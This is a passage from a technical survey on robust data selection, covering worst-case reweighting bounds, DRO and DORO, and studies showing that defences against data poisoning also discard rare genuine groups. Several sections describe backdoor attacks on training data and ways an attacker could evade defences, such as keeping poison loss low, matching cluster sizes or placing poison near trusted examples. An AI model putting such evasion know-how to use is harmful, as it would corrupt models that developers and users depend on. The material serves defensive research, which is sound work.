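The method then removes the example whose removal gives the lowest bound, and repeats this until *k* examples remain. For larger datasets, it finds the worst training weights only once, at the start, or ranks all the examples once and removes the lowest-ranked ones together. None of these shortcuts is guaranteed to find the best subset, but the bound holds for any subset they produce.

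### Convex training and deep networks

The third step works only if the training objective is strongly convex, meaning it has a single lowest point and rises around it at least at a known rate. Logistic regression and support vector machines with the usual penalty meet this condition. Deep networks don't, and retraining them can end at very different parameters. The method also handles only two classes.

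Tanaka and colleagues suggest two approximations for networks. One is the neural tangent kernel, which treats a network as if its output changed linearly with its parameters. The other fixes every layer except the last, which becomes a logistic regression on the features from the earlier layers. For their main image experiment, they took 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of vehicles and animals, chose subsets using fixed features, and trained a whole ResNet-50 on each subset. The guarantee covers the simple classifier on the fixed features, not the full network they trained.

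On small tables of data, with between 270 and 1,000 examples each, they report that their method had higher accuracy under the worst weighting than herding, greedy k-center, selection near the decision boundary and random sampling. On the images, it generally did better than six other selectors, which did not include random sampling. They plot these results without stating the size of the gains. The tests measured the same kind of error that the method is designed to minimise, on reweighted data from the same source, so they don't show how a selected subset would perform after a real change, such as a move to a different hospital.

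With a weak penalty λ, the range of possible parameters was so wide that the guarantee failed after removing a few examples or changing the weights slightly. With a stronger penalty, the guarantee held under larger changes, but the model was less accurate even when trained on all the data.

### Choosing the distance

The developer cannot learn from the data how different deployment will be, so someone has to choose the distance in advance. In their experiments, Tanaka and colleagues imagine that the weight of every example with a positive label changes from 1 to *a*, and set the distance to the size of that change. The imagined change only sets the distance, and the method then allows any change of that size, whichever examples it affects.

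They also assume a distance of at most 1 for the training weights, which is very small. One of their datasets has about 800 training examples, about half of them positive. A distance of 1 would allow the weights of the positive examples to change by at most about 5%.

A developer who can name a plausible shift can work out the distance it requires. If a group's share changes from *g* to *g*′ in a dataset of *n* examples, and the weights average 1, the distance is

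$$\rho=\sqrt{n}\;\frac{|g'-g|}{\sqrt{g\,(1-g)}}$$

In a dataset of 1,000, the shift from 5% to 50% at the start of this section is a distance of about 65. A distance of 1 would cover only a rise from 5% to 5.7%.

However, a distance of 65 makes the bound very weak. The bound is about 72% when 900 of 1,000 validation examples are certain to be correct, and about 22% even when 990 are. It covers the case where all the extra weight falls on the examples the model gets wrong, which is worse than most real shifts. A large distance for the training weights also widens the range of possible parameters, so fewer validation examples pass the test in step 4. Once hardly any pass, every subset has a bound near 100%, and the method can't be used to choose among them.

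The choice of distance can also determine which subset the developer picks. Suppose only the shares of the two groups can change, and the developer compares subsets A and B by their worst error over the allowed range.

| Largest share allowed for the rare group | Worst error, A | Worst error, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no shift) | 5.3% | 6.3% | A |
| 8% | 6.1% | 6.5% | A |
| 20% | 9.2% | 7.2% | B |
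| 50% | 17% | 9% | B |

If the developer allows for 8% and the real share is 50%, the model's error is 17%, and the earlier figure of 6.1% no longer applies. If the developer allows for 50% and nothing changes, choosing B adds one percentage point of error. That may be acceptable where mistakes on the rare group are serious. Before choosing, a developer can also calculate the bound at several distances to see how quickly the guarantee weakens.

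A model trained on the subset can still do well when the shift exceeds the chosen distance, since the shift may favour inputs that the model handles correctly. But reweighting the pool cannot account for kinds of input that the pool lacks, however large the distance, because there are no such examples to upweight. It also cannot represent concept shift, where the correct labels for the same inputs change.

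## Why removing poison can also remove the rare examples that deployment needs

Reweighting can prepare a model for a rare group only if the selector has kept some of that group's examples, but a defence against poison may have removed them. Like many poisoned examples, genuine examples of a rare group often lie far from the rest of the pool and have a high loss. Defences against outliers give such examples less weight, while methods for distribution shift give them more.

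### Two clusters of 1,000 documents

Suppose two of the 100 clusters in the pool of 1,000,000 documents have 1,000 documents each. An attacker planted one cluster. The other holds genuine advice on repairing hearing aids, a topic that is rare in the pool but that many users will ask about. The developer can select up to 50,000 documents.

| Rule | Planted documents kept | Hearing-aid documents kept |
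|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | about 50 | about 50 |
| Equal quotas | 500 | 500 |
| Drop the smallest clusters | 0 | 0 |

A rule that uses only cluster size has to treat the poison and the hearing-aid advice alike when their clusters are the same size. The developer can change the quotas, but the poison will still survive at the same average rate as the advice. Attackers can also match whatever size the rule favours, because they choose how many documents to plant.

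### Training for the worst cases

Methods for distribution shift often use the loss of each example to find groups that nobody has labelled. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, trains a model for the worst distribution within a chosen range. One version minimises the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average loss on the worst share α of the data:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)=\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\Big\}$$

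Here (*x*)₊ is *x* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the best η is the loss that separates the worst share α from the rest. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the formula's value, so a developer can protect groups without knowing what they are.

The method also concentrates on outliers. Suppose a pool has 90 common examples with a loss of 0.1, eight rare ones with a loss of 2, and two outliers with a loss of 5. The average loss on the worst 10% is 2.6, and the two outliers account for 38% of it.

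In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that DRO was unstable on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. After they removed the 1,000 training examples with the highest losses, about a fifth of the dataset, DRO trained steadily. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, DRO became unstable again, while ordinary training hardly changed. They acknowledge that they may have removed good examples too. They measured accuracy only on four broad groups (white, other, male and female), so the test could not show whether the removal harmed a smaller group.

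### DORO

Their remedy discards a fixed share ε of the data before looking for the worst cases. With CVaR, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\inf_{P'}\Big\{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P'):\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon\tilde P'\ \text{for some}\ \tilde P'\Big\}$$

*P*_train is the observed data and *P*′ is what remains after the developer removes a share ε. Removing the highest losses gives the lowest value, so each training step works as follows:

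1. Compute the loss of every example in a batch.
2. Set aside the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Update the model to lower the average loss on the worst share α of the rest.

In the main CelebA test, each batch had 400 images. With ε at 0.5% and α at 20%, DORO set aside two images at each step and trained on about 80 of the other 398. An image set aside in one step can return in a later one.

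The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA and CivilComments each had 16 overlapping groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | DORO with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

These gains depend on group labels, because Zhai and colleagues used them in the validation data to pick the best model from each training run. When they instead picked the CelebA model with the highest average accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 45.4% with DORO and 45.8% with ordinary training. Picking the model with the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO objective did no better.

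### Setting the discarded share wrongly

In the pool of 100 examples, the right value of ε is 2%.

| Share discarded | What DORO discards | Average loss on the worst 10% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 2.60 |
| 2% | Both outliers | 1.65 |
| 6% | Both outliers and four rare examples | 0.91 |
| 10% | Both outliers and all eight rare examples | 0.10 |

With ε at 10%, the objective looks excellent because it excludes the rare group, so training does not optimize for that group. Even the right ε works only if the outliers have the highest losses. If their loss were 1 instead of 5, an ε of 2% would remove two rare examples and keep both outliers.

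On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose as ε increased to 0.5%, then fell. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise, but they inferred this from the accuracy curve. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so discarding 1%, or about 1,628 images, could remove all of them.

### When the data fit two explanations

Zhai and colleagues also prove that no method can always make the right choice from the pool alone. In an example like the one in their proof, a developer wants the model with the lowest average loss on its worst 10% of documents. Model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the documents and 0 on the rest, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on every document.

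The pool is the same whether the 1% of documents are genuine or planted by an attacker. If they are genuine, model A scores 1 and model B scores 0.5, so B is better. If they were planted, model A has no loss on the genuine documents, so A is better.

DORO's error grows with ε at the fastest rate this argument makes unavoidable, so it is close to the best possible method for arbitrary outliers. But the guarantee for small groups is weak. If σ² limits the average squared loss, the loss on the worst group is at most the larger of three times the DORO objective and

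$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where α is the smallest group's share. The limit on squared loss already implies that no group's average loss exceeds σ/√α. The guarantee improves on that only if 9ε/(1 − ε) is less than α, which means the smallest group must be about nine times as large as the discarded share. The planted cluster and the hearing-aid cluster are the same size.

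### Later methods

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO to models that predict how long patients will survive. The usual loss for these models compares patients with one another, so a developer can't simply sort patients by loss. The method instead adjusts two sets of weights, one to reduce the influence of suspected outliers and the other to emphasise the remaining patients whose survival is hardest to predict.

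Of the 3,000 simulated patients, 90% belonged to a majority group, 8% belonged to a minority group and 2% were outliers. The C-index is roughly the share of pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order. For the worse-off group, it was about 0.55 with a standard model and near 0.70 with the new method and ε at 5%. Discarding more than the 2% who were outliers worked here, though 5% was still less than the minority's 8%. The outliers were also easy to spot, because risk factors affected them in the opposite direction from the majority and twice as strongly.

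When survival times were altered for 2% of a training set of breast cancer patients, the new method had a worst-group C-index of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for DRO alone and 0.50 for a standard model. On a second dataset, all three scores were between 0.62 and 0.63, a difference well within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, which makes this a more realistic test than DORO's. They did not test an attacker who keeps the poison's loss low.

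Other work changes the range of distributions that DRO considers. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) notes that outliers move the observed data away from the true distribution, so the developer has to allow for a larger distance between them. It proposes a distance measure that allows adjustments to the observed distribution but penalizes them. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) proves that an algorithm can come within a constant factor of the best worst-group result despite arbitrary label errors, but only for a single artificial neuron and with known groups.

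### Measuring poisoning and worst-group accuracy together

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested the conflict with actual attacks. They used two methods that help rare groups without needing group labels. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. GEORGE clusters examples by a first model's embeddings and gives small clusters more weight.

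The researchers planted backdoor images that made up 1% of the training set. The rarest genuine group was 1.2% of Waterbirds and 0.9% of CelebA, so the poison and the rare group were almost the same size, as in the two-cluster example. The last column shows the attack success rate when the researchers manually kept the poison from getting extra weight.

| Method and dataset | Poison given extra weight | Rarest group given extra weight | Common groups given extra weight | Attack success rate | Attack success rate, no extra weight on poison |
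|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 94.6% | 5.0% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% | 97.7% | 0.3% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% | 15.8% | 0.4% |

GEORGE put most of the poison and most of the rarest group in the same small cluster, so it may be optimistic to assume that they form separate clusters. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 79.3% when the poison got extra weight and 79.2% when it did not, so this metric did not reveal the attack.

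They then tested EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients. It kept the backdoor's success rate below 1%, but it removed the rarest group at about the same rate as the poison. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5% with EPIC and 54.8% when they stopped it from removing rare examples. Average accuracy was about 94% either way. The gap was much smaller on the full dataset (43.6% against 45.9%) and within the variation between runs.

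Combining the approaches did not solve the problem. The researchers used EPIC to flag suspicious images in Waterbirds, then ran Just Train Twice without giving those images extra weight. Getting the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. If EPIC had flagged only poison, the model could have reached worst-group accuracy above 80% with the same protection.

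Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why loss is a poor guide. With two classes, a model that assigns 95% probability to a common image's correct label assigns 5% to the wrong one. If an attacker gives the image the wrong label, its loss will be higher than that of a rare image whose correct label gets 30%. Any loss cutoff low enough to include the rare image will then also include the poisoned one.

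They prove that this ordering holds with high probability if the model's predictions vary little within each group. This condition is strict, since guaranteeing the order 90% of the time in this example would require a standard deviation of at most about three percentage points. The proof also covers only methods that give extra weight to everything above a cutoff. If poison reliably had the highest losses and ε were set correctly, DORO could discard the poison and keep the rare group. However, the researchers did not test DORO, and an attacker could choose images that avoid the highest losses.

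### Information that could separate the clusters

Provenance, the record of where each document came from, could help if one unknown supplier had contributed the whole planted cluster. But reliable records are difficult to keep for text from the open web. The supplier test in CONCERT would not be enough. If each cluster came from a different supplier and equal quotas kept 500 documents from both, the two suppliers would look equally suspicious. An attacker can also use several names or buy the domain of a trusted website.

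A small trusted set gives the developer examples of what the rare group should look like. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, use one to set the training weights. Their method, POTER, starts with validation images that have correct class and group labels, and gives the rare groups most of the weight. Within each class, it finds the cheapest way to move the training distribution onto this reference set. Each training image gets a value *f*_i, which is high if giving the image more weight would make the move more expensive. Its training weight is

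$$w_i=\frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more uneven. A mislabelled image usually lies far from the trusted images with the same label, so it gets little weight even if its loss is high.

With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels wrong, worst-group accuracy was 85.3% with POTER and 52.2% with Group DRO, which gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. When 60% of the labels in the rare groups were wrong, POTER still reached 78.3%, while a method that corrects labels by comparing neighbouring examples fell to 7.5%. Jo and colleagues tested wrong labels, not planted poison. An attacker could get extra weight for correctly labelled poison by placing it close to the trusted rare images.

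The trusted set also has to contain the rare group. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the pool has a 37% chance of including no hearing-aid advice, and the developer would have to check about 10,000 to find ten such documents. Searching for them directly would take less work, but the developer has to know that the group exists. The Meta-Sift study found that even one poisoned image in the trusted set can defeat a detector.

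People could label the groups instead. *ProME* describes labelling every example as costly or infeasible for large datasets, but people could read a sample from each small cluster. Twenty documents might be enough to recognise gibberish or obvious false claims. Subtle changes are harder to notice, and people in the Meta-Sift study flagged altered images with unchanged labels only slightly more often than clean ones. An attacker could also bribe or impersonate the labellers.

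Selecting examples by how a model behaves on them during training requires no outside information, but the developer has to train at least one model on the pool, including the poison. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that EL2N and prediction entropy were much better than chance at identifying examples that contradict a spurious correlation, while embedding distances were close to chance on three realistic datasets. Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection, which keeps uncertain examples, might therefore keep the hearing-aid advice and remove an easily learned backdoor.

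Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues doubt that this would work against a realistic attacker, because a model is slow to learn a backdoor from only a few examples. In their tests, the first model in Just Train Twice misclassified nearly all the poison. They had regularised that model heavily, and on CelebA they trained it for only one epoch, so an ordinary model might have learned the backdoor sooner. The attacker can also deliberately make poison harder to learn, for example by giving some of it random labels.
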